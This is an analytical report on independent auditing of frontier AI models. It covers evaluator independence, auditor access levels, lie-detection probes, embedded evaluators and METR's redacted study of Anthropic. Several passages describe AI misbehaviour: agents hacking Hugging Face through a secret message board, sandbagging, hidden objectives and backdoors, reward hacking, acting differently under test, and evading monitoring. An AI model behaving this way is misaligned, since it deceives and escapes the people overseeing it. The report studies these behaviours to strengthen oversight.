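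Kestrel itself is not eligible for the scientific panel, because members join as individuals, but its director could apply. The ban might not apply to the director, who is not the developer's employee and has no personal contract with it. The director would have to declare Kestrel's income from the developer, and the Commission could then refuse the application or restrict the director's role. If the director did the same work as a self-employed consultant, the contract would be personal and the ban would almost certainly apply, even though the director needs the developer's money in both cases.

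Kestrel would have almost no chance of being appointed as an independent expert to evaluate this developer's model while the contract was running. It would also have trouble getting appointed to evaluate a competitor's model, because the Commission considers contracts with any provider and the competitor would surely object. A contract that had ended 13 months earlier would fall outside the minimum period. The Commission could still take it into account, but might decide that it needed a virologist more than an expert with no past ties to providers.

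Although Kestrel is invented, this kind of arrangement exists. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. It said at the same time that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

### The dispute over money and personal ties

According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. METR is a frequent target of this criticism. One of the lead outside investigators of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left the company to work at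 METR.

METR has said it takes no funding from leading AI developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. That timing only partly answers the criticism, because people often discuss a board seat well before they take it. The EU panel's declaration form would have required a member to report a spouse's position like this one.

AI companies and safety officials also reply that the research community has always been small and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to testing models. Both points are true and help explain why the ties are so common, but they don't show that the ties are harmless.

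The most detailed criticism is in the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The paper examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and Transluce, and found the same people in several of them. For example, a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser to Transluce. Many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose priorities include catastrophic risks from AI.

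*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the Forum's own standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist covers whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company they are evaluating or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects that this misses recent jobs, past consultancy work and job offers. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. By that measure, the EU panel's five years look strict and the 12-month minimum for Article 92 experts looks lenient.

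One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks itself, which was more than the checklist required. It deserves credit for this, but it should also have taken the evaluator off the assessment, because someone who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient even when the talks are disclosed.

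Another example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose in November 2026 to assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 forbids an evaluator from being controlled by the company it evaluates but not by that company's competitors, although the evaluator must disclose any shares a competitor holds in it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If the Commission considered Goodfire as an Article 92 expert, it would have to examine the investment, because it checks independence from all providers.

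#### Donations from employees

Many evaluators refuse money from AI companies but accept it from those companies' employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations without conditions, and nothing from the companies themselves. The policy allows paid evaluations, which Transluce would disclose, but Transluce had not done any when it last updated the policy.

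Individual donors have much less control over an evaluator than a client has, because an employee can't cancel a contract or withhold a model. But employees of these companies often own shares in them, so an evaluator could lose more than one such donor at once by publishing a very damaging report. Transluce publishes figures that let readers judge this for themselves, which makes it more open than many organisations that simply call themselves independent.

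The EU rules deal poorly with donations from a provider's staff. The panel's form has a question about research support from a "legal entity or other body", which a member could read as excluding gifts from individuals. A later question about anything else that might undermine independence should cover these gifts, but the member has to decide they are relevant. The AI Office could fix this by asking external evaluators what share of their income comes from a provider's staff.

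#### Could other organisations do the work?

Consultancies and defence contractors are one alternative. Booz Allen, which is both, already evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations fail to measure important things, such as how often a model creates security flaws in software. Booz Allen competes for this work, but others have made similar complaints. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) also reported doubts about the state of the science.

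Large consultancies may depend less on any one developer's fee than a company like Kestrel does, but they often have other business with AI companies. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations argued that evaluators inside AI companies should have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies. They also argued that leading AI companies should not own evaluators, that payment should not depend on the findings, and that funding should continue after an unflattering report.

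These conditions are stricter than the critics might expect from people in the field. However, the letter does not oppose fees themselves, and a fixed fee can still put pressure on an evaluator that needs the next one. The signatories include Gleave, Brundage and two other members of the EU's scientific panel, who all signed in a personal capacity. The panel can advise the AI Office on how to evaluate models, so those members should stay out of any advice that affects their own organisations' scores.

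### Accreditation and common standards

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes loosening the tie between developer and evaluator through a separate body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Its statement that safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by companies or evaluators they select is exaggerated, since CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models without needing the company's permission. But the proposal is right to combine accreditation with funding, because with accreditation alone, Kestrel could show that its staff were competent but would still need the developer's €500,000.

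The AI Office is considering a form of accreditation too. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 asks whether evaluators who work inside AI companies should have public qualification tiers, and whether a regulator such as the Office should assign them. It also asks how to take account of work that evaluators can't share because of confidentiality agreements. This is a problem for the most experienced evaluators, whose best evidence of skill may be a report that only the developer has read.

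If the Office graded evaluators, it would be assessing some of the organisations it might want to hire for its own evaluations. It would have an incentive to grade generously, because a strict standard would leave it with fewer experts to hire. A separate accreditation body could avoid this, but it would need its own specialists, and there are already too few.

A European taskforce could also set common standards. The existing taskforce of the Code's signatories could agree on security requirements, so that evaluators do not have to meet different ones for each developer. But it would be a bad place to decide how independent an evaluator must be, because its members are the companies whose models need testing.

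The January workshop may also discuss rotating individual evaluators and requiring cooling-off periods, during which a person could not move between a developer and an evaluator of its models. A cooling-off period would have dealt with the METR evaluator's job talks better than any disclosure form. But it would make the work less attractive, since AI companies are among the main employers of people with these skills, and evaluation organizations would probably have to pay more to recruit them.

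## How much access auditors get and what it lets them establish

Even an evaluator with no ties to the industry can report only on what a developer lets it see. Suppose Kestrel, the invented company in Copenhagen, wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An ordinary subscription would let it check little more than how the chatbot answers suspicious questions, while an employee's access would also let it check what information the model contains, how the developer trained it and who decided to release it.

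### Eight kinds of access

| What Kestrel gets | A claim it can test | A claim it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The chatbot refuses simple requests for help with a dangerous virus | The underlying model lacks dangerous knowledge |
| A programming interface (API) | The model refuses at least 99% of a large set of dangerous requests | No unusual prompt gets past the refusals |
| A version without safeguards | The model makes serious mistakes when it explains how to grow a virus | The model was not underperforming on purpose |
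| Reasoning traces | The model's written reasoning shows no plan to fail the test | The written reasoning is complete and accurate |
| Activations and weights | The model has no hidden trigger of a known type | The developer has no other, more dangerous model |
| Training records | The developer filtered virology papers out of the training data | The records cover every training run |
| Staff interviews | The biosecurity team knows the release rules | Managers have always followed those rules |
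| Internal documents | The required people approved this model's release | The company has handed over every relevant document |

Testing the public product comes too late to influence the release. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's filters can hide information the model could otherwise provide, and that message limits can leave an evaluator with too few answers for reliable statistics.

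Through an API, Kestrel can send thousands of prompts automatically, ideally before the release. Researchers call this black-box access because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Testing this way is poor at detecting rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, though a product with millions of users could produce that answer every day.

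A version without safeguards lacks the training that makes a model refuse and the classifiers (separate programs that block certain prompts and answers), but access to it is still black-box access. Kestrel may still face a model that deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Reasoning traces help auditors detect sandbagging, but a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produced its answer.

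With grey-box access, an evaluator sees some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each word. Kestrel could use them to calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without asking the model 10,000 times. It might also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on Kestrel's own examples), which can bring out abilities that prompting misses. White-box access shows all of the model's internals, including its activations. An evaluator can change these while the model is running and see how the answers change.

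*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. This is good evidence that deep access helps auditors, although it doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

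An auditor could also use records of which chips ran, and for how long, to check a developer's claim that training its model took fewer operations than the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The auditor would have to trust that the records were complete.

Interviews and documents work best together. A release checklist might show that the biosecurity team approved a model, and an interview might reveal that the team had one afternoon to review it.

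One kind of access generally can't replace another. For example, Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find through prompts alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. Deeper access also takes more time to use, and evaluators are often short of time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the 20 business days in the Code of Practice. An evaluator can run ready-made tests in a week, but will struggle to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

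Auditors can also have deep access in one respect and shallow access in another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying how its agents had hacked Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis focused on how the agents had coordinated the attack through a secret message board. But Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. They could therefore reconstruct what the agents had done, but not recreate the situation to see whether the model would do it again.

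### Trading access for data or computing power

Companies and auditors mostly argue about access to the model. Goyal and colleagues ask whether an auditor with less access could compensate with more data or computing power.

In their formal setting, an auditor wants to estimate some property of a model, written ψ. It collects information S, which consists of its queries and whatever the developer reveals in response. It then trains a probe, h, a small neural network that turns this information into an estimate, h(S). A score measures how close the estimates come to the truth on examples that the probe has not seen before. The auditor has three resources:

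- Access, ℓ, starts at 0, where the auditor sees only the model's output. At 1 it also sees the numerical scores behind the output, and each further level adds one hidden layer (a stage of the model's internal computation), starting with the one nearest the output.
- Data, n, is the number of queries the auditor can make.
- Computing power, p, is the number of parameters in the probe.

The researchers train probes for every combination of ℓ, n and p, and keep the best score for each. They then draw contour lines through the combinations that reach the same score. If a line joins a combination with little access and a lot of data to one with more access and less data, the auditor can make up for less access with more data. The researchers call such resources "fungible".

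#### Fairness and manipulation

The results differ greatly between tasks. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, such as men and women:

Δ = |average of f(x) for group 1 − average of f(x) for group 0|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics x. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

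Access mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer who secretly returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of how much data or computing power they had. Seeing the model's numerical scores added 0.08 on average, and seeing its three hidden layers added about another 0.11. That brings the average to roughly 0.7, which is far from reliable, although it includes auditors with very little data.

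#### Detecting lies

The third task used four openly published language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with instructions to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

Imagine 100 pairs of replies, each with one lie and one honest answer, where the auditor has to pick out the lie. On the paper's average scores:

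| Transcripts for training the probe | Hidden layers visible | Pairs the auditor gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | None | About 90 |
| 100 | One | About 92 |
| 3,000 | One | About 98 |

One hidden layer therefore improved the score slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Each further layer added very little. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. Mistral's model was an exception, since more data could make up for the missing layers.

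The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, where a model under pressure gives a different answer than usual, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data sometimes made the probes less accurate, probably because they had learned features specific to one kind of lie. This is a serious problem for auditors, who can't know in advance how a new model might deceive them.

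#### How far the results apply

The method assumes a researcher who already has every level of access and knows the correct answers. A real auditor seldom has thousands of confirmed lies from a new model. The scores also depend on the probes the researchers tried, so a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The results on fairness and manipulation are weak evidence about a model like GPT-5 because they come from tiny classifiers with five inputs. The experiments do not cover access to weights, training records, documents or staff.

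The paper's claim that access, data and computing power can substitute for one another is only partly convincing. In the manipulation task, no amount of data made up for seeing only the prediction, and in the lie detection task more data usually wasn't enough either. But the paper is right that rules and contracts should specify all three together. An auditor checking for discrimination should probably negotiate for more free queries before seeking access to the weights. An auditor looking for deception might get most of the benefit from access to one hidden layer, which a developer could provide through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

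### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues first ask how confident the public needs to be in an audit, and then what access the auditor needs. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the company as well as its models.

| Level | What it requires | What confidence it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, reasoning traces and log-probability data; some interviews and company statements | The auditor found no glaring problems, but relied heavily on what the company said | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
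| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and interviews across departments | The auditor's conclusions rest mainly on its own evidence; it can detect negligence and selective reporting | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine anything | The conclusions are very likely true; the auditor can detect most concealment | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
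| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including unannounced inspections and tests of the chips | The conclusions hold even if a well-funded company is trying to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they expected it to be feasible by the middle of that year if companies invested in protecting their intellectual property and auditors standardised their methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were very unsure about both. AAL-4 is meant for situations like an arms-control treaty, in which the United States and China, for example, might have to verify each other's promises about AI.

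Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Kestrel's €500,000 contract would therefore pay for limited assurance at best. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay, so Kestrel could not lead such an audit under its current contract.

AAL-1 is a modest baseline. According to the proposal itself, some other fields would not count such an examination as an audit. It is still a sensible place to start, because auditors can do it now and it produces more evidence than a company's self-assessment. But a company could mislead people by advertising an AAL-1 audit as proof that its model is safe, when the auditor only spent a few weeks on it and found nothing obviously wrong.

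The levels also fit poorly when a company gives uneven access. AAL-1 requires that auditors can query the main model. The investigators at OpenAI could not do this, although they worked on the company's premises, which is more than AAL-1 requires. An audit report should therefore give the level and describe the access the auditor had.

### What companies fear, and how to give access safely

Companies have good reason to be careful with the weights, since a thief who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. They also worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and that one who tests several companies' models might carry know-how from one company to another. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Staff also have to supervise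 evaluators, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

The companies' case against giving evaluators API access is fairly weak. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can already use ordinary APIs to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. A company that accepts this risk from thousands of anonymous customers can probably accept it from a few evaluators who have signed a contract. The case against giving access to weights and versions without safeguards, which customers never see, is much stronger, but it is mainly a case against letting evaluators take copies away.

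#### On-site rooms

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer evaluations on the company's premises, where the model weights can stay. They consider a compulsory international system unrealistic for now because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying. They suggest voluntary visits in the meantime, and the investigation at OpenAI shows that a company will sometimes agree to one.

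When a company negotiates a merger, a "clean team" studies the other company's secrets in a closed room or on an isolated computer system, and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could likewise lend evaluators monitored laptops and let only some of them see the most sensitive files.

Even when working from a room in San Francisco, a European evaluator such as Kestrel might need a licence or an American partner, because American export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see.

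#### Controlled computing environments

A company can also let evaluators run certain analyses on its servers through a special API, which returns the results but not the weights. This is probably the most practical way to give grey-box access, and it can support some white-box methods too.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot look into. It goes further because it can hide the evaluator's tests from the company as well as the model from the evaluator. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, would offer even stronger protection, but Tlaie and Farrell considered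 it far from ready for large language models.

#### Checks on inputs and outputs

Before a test, the evaluator can check the model's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to confirm that nobody has swapped the model for a safer one. If the company allows it, the evaluator can repeat the check against the version that customers get.

After a test, the company can check that the results reveal no secrets before they leave the secure system. One method of protecting secrets, differential privacy, adds random noise to the results so that nobody can work out individual details. The company and the evaluator need to agree on these protections beforehand, because noise that protects a trade secret could also hide a small but dangerous effect. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof could show that a model had passed a test without revealing anything else about it, but it was unclear in 2025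 whether the method would work for the largest models.

#### Legal safeguards

Contracts can include confidentiality clauses with penalties, rules on storing data and a clear list of what the evaluator may examine. Tlaie and Farrell warn that these terms must not weaken protections for whistleblowers. Penalties deter careless or dishonest evaluators, but they can't recover stolen weights, so they can only supplement technical protection.

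The threats range from an evaluator accidentally posting a password online to a foreign intelligence service breaking into its computers. A company with 15 staff can train them not to post passwords, but it has little chance against a determined state. These threats give the developer a strong reason to keep the weights in its own building, but little reason to bar Kestrel from entering.

### Access by contract and access by order

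An external evaluator gets whatever access the developer agrees to. Charnock and colleagues argue that "appropriate" access under the Code means, at minimum, 20 business days of black-box access, including reasoning traces and versions of the model without safeguards. The Code already promises evaluators these traces and versions after a model's release, and providing them before release should be about as risky and expensive as providing them afterwards. The argument is persuasive, but the AI Office does not have to accept it.

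They also consider access to log-probabilities and fine-tuning "clearly within reach" for leading companies, some of which had offered it before. They would reserve white-box access for larger jumps in ability or for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results.

The Commission does not have to negotiate for the weights or for employee-level access, because it can fine a developer that refuses. A developer that refuses an evaluator risks only criticism in a report.

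But a contract can give an auditor access that the Commission may not be able to demand. A developer can let an evaluator interview its engineers, read internal messages and examine a model months before release. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that some developers will agree to unusually deep access. The Commission has no express power to interview staff in a model investigation, so it could have AAL-3 access to a model but know little more about the company than an AAL-1 auditor.

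The Commission also needs skilled people and computing power to use its access. Few evaluators have experience with white-box tests on the largest closed models, and the article on access in the European Commission's implementing regulation does not settle who pays for the computing. For a question such as whether a model discriminates, many free queries could be more useful to the Commission than a copy of the weights.

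## Evaluators inside AI companies and the control of what they publish

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, though no law required it. The evaluators could see far more than a customer can, but both companies kept some control over what the evaluators could tell the public. The first large study from these arrangements was METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Within a month, a committee of the British Parliament asked for the evidence that Anthropic had removed from the assessment.

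### What each company agreed to

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised stronger outside assessment in September. On 15 October the company announced that it had started to give a six-member team from METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team received company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026).

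Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses. The evaluators therefore read this information on the public's behalf and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic likened them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because Anthropic can ask them to leave, whereas a bank has no such power over its examiners.

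Anthropic also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. It is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Evaluators other than METR get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September by promising the same. Two months later, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works on site, in a secure environment, on questions it has agreed with OpenAI.

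Two of the four published details of their work:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the training and controls that are meant to keep them safe. They will look for this during training, in tests and in OpenAI's internal use of its models, and will check whether a model's reasoning would give it away.
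- Transluce is staying for six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests. It wants to know how well these detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Transluce's project is modest but useful, because a good result on OpenAI's tests means very little if the tests are bad at catching deception, and an outsider who reads only the results would not know.

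METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports before October, under older terms, which makes it possible to see what changed.

| | METR's review under the older terms | METR inside Anthropic | Assessors inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One section of Anthropic's August risk report | Risk assessments, such as November's study of research speed | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Access | The internal version of the report | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Limited to what the agreed scope covers |
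| Time | A fairly light review | Eleven weeks for the November study | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Can the company block publication? | Yes | No | Assessors publish independently |
| What can it remove or delay? | Any part of the review | Any non-public information | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | None, but METR gets free use of Anthropic's models | METR takes no money from AI companies |

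#### Is this employee-level access?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but agreed that the access fell well short of Altman's promise.

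OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise and appears to be retreating from it. OpenAI could still widen access later, since this is only the first phase.

Apollo Research had itself set a higher standard in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot. It argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Tests shortly before release miss a model's earlier internal use and any weaknesses in the company's procedures, and a model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual. Apollo added that pre-release tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging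 Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

The pilot addresses much of this, because Apollo's staff can study models during training and internal use. But an assessor with a fixed scope may have to negotiate before looking into something odd, while an employee can usually just ask a colleague. For example, if Transluce found signs that OpenAI's training was rewarding deception, its six-week agreement to review tests might not let it examine the training. Apollo was probably still right to accept the offer, because it insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers will at least know what it couldn't examine.

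### The negotiations over publication

Amodei said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

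The companies' main worry was that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival. One of the sources said the proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such rule must apply to individuals rather than organisations.

The worry about leaks is reasonable because the same few evaluators move between direct competitors, and Reuters noted that these companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations on the stock market. But the precautions would also have drawbacks. For example, an engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator that managers rushed a safety check if another employee is sitting in to guard against leaks.

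A harder problem is that a company's secrets and its safety evidence are often the same information. Someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose a developer has found a training method that doubles the rate at which its models improve. Rivals would want to know how it works, but an outsider would also need to know this to judge whether the company can keep its models under control.

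#### The terms METR works under

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it would not have a veto over METR's reports and would require only narrow redactions. This improved on the older terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of a METR review or stop METR from publishing it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed those older terms in October.

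Anthropic used neither power on that review. METR made some minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic no longer had a veto over METR's next big report, published two weeks later, but it removed a great deal from it.

The most likely explanation is that the earlier review contained little that needed protecting because it relied entirely on one report written by Anthropic, while the later report drew on internal data and interviews. This suggests that publication terms matter more when evaluators have deeper access, and that an evaluator that gains both better access and a ban on company vetoes may still be able to publish a smaller share of what it knows.

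METR has partly addressed companies' control over what evaluators publish. It published its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, and its reports now begin with a statement about redactions. Under these terms, METR can disclose whether the company removed anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed. Apollo Research calls its own version of this right "meta-transparency". Any evaluator should refuse to work without such a right. It does the company almost no harm, because readers learn that evidence is missing without learning the secret.

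#### Why the evidence matters as well as the verdict

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no settled methods exist for measuring the risk. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. In her view, evaluators should spend less time checking companies' claims and more time producing new evidence, and should publish as much of that evidence as they can.

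Cotra expects three benefits. Developers would learn from one another's safety work, which they can rarely discuss privately because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the companies, who don't profit from moving fast, could take part in setting standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators' work, which is hard to do when an evaluator only delivers a verdict, since it might have been careless or too friendly with the company.

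Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but not that they had judged every difficult question correctly. Cotra thought the investigation of the Hugging Face attack came fairly close to this ideal, even though the team did not share its prompts or code. She also accepted that some redactions were unavoidable. The report METR published six weeks later fell much further short of it.

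### METR's study of Anthropic's research

Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. If this speeds up progress a lot, safety work and regulation have less time to keep up. On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which aimed to measure this effect.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, the number of employees and their use of AI.

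#### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. This conclusion applies to tasks with clear criteria for success. It may not apply to vaguer work, such as choosing which research idea to pursue.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year, METR's central estimate implies that it now rises by 19. The answer depends a good deal on how METR did the analysis:

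| Analysis | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier numbers for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

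METR then guessed that AI itself caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, perhaps about 80%. The rest would come from things like extra staff or computing power. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The 80% figure is probably the most important number in the study, because a speed-up that comes from AI could compound as the models improve. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Anyone can collect test scores for released models, but estimating how much Claude contributed to Anthropic's research requires knowing how its teams work.

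#### A difference between the public and private reports

METR also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the internal version as less definite. The internal version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

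METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the main indicators in the private version. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by writing "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but it left out a possibility that Anthropic took seriously. Only someone who could read both versions could have noticed the omission, which makes this a good example of what inside access can achieve. In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

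#### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

There are good reasons to take that explanation seriously. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing unwelcome findings, including the difference between the two versions of its risk report. And if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was studying. But the same information is also worth a lot of money to Anthropic's competitors. Safety and commercial concerns lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

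The redactions do more damage here than they would in many other audits, where the findings are more clear-cut. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Another expert who saw the same evidence might conclude that AI was responsible for 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, but the redactions prevent outsiders from properly making that argument.

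METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It says this table and other notes in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

### A parliamentary committee asks for the full report

On 27 November, the MP Liam Byrne wrote to Anthropic as chair of the Commons committee that covers business, science and trade. He asked for the unredacted report by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

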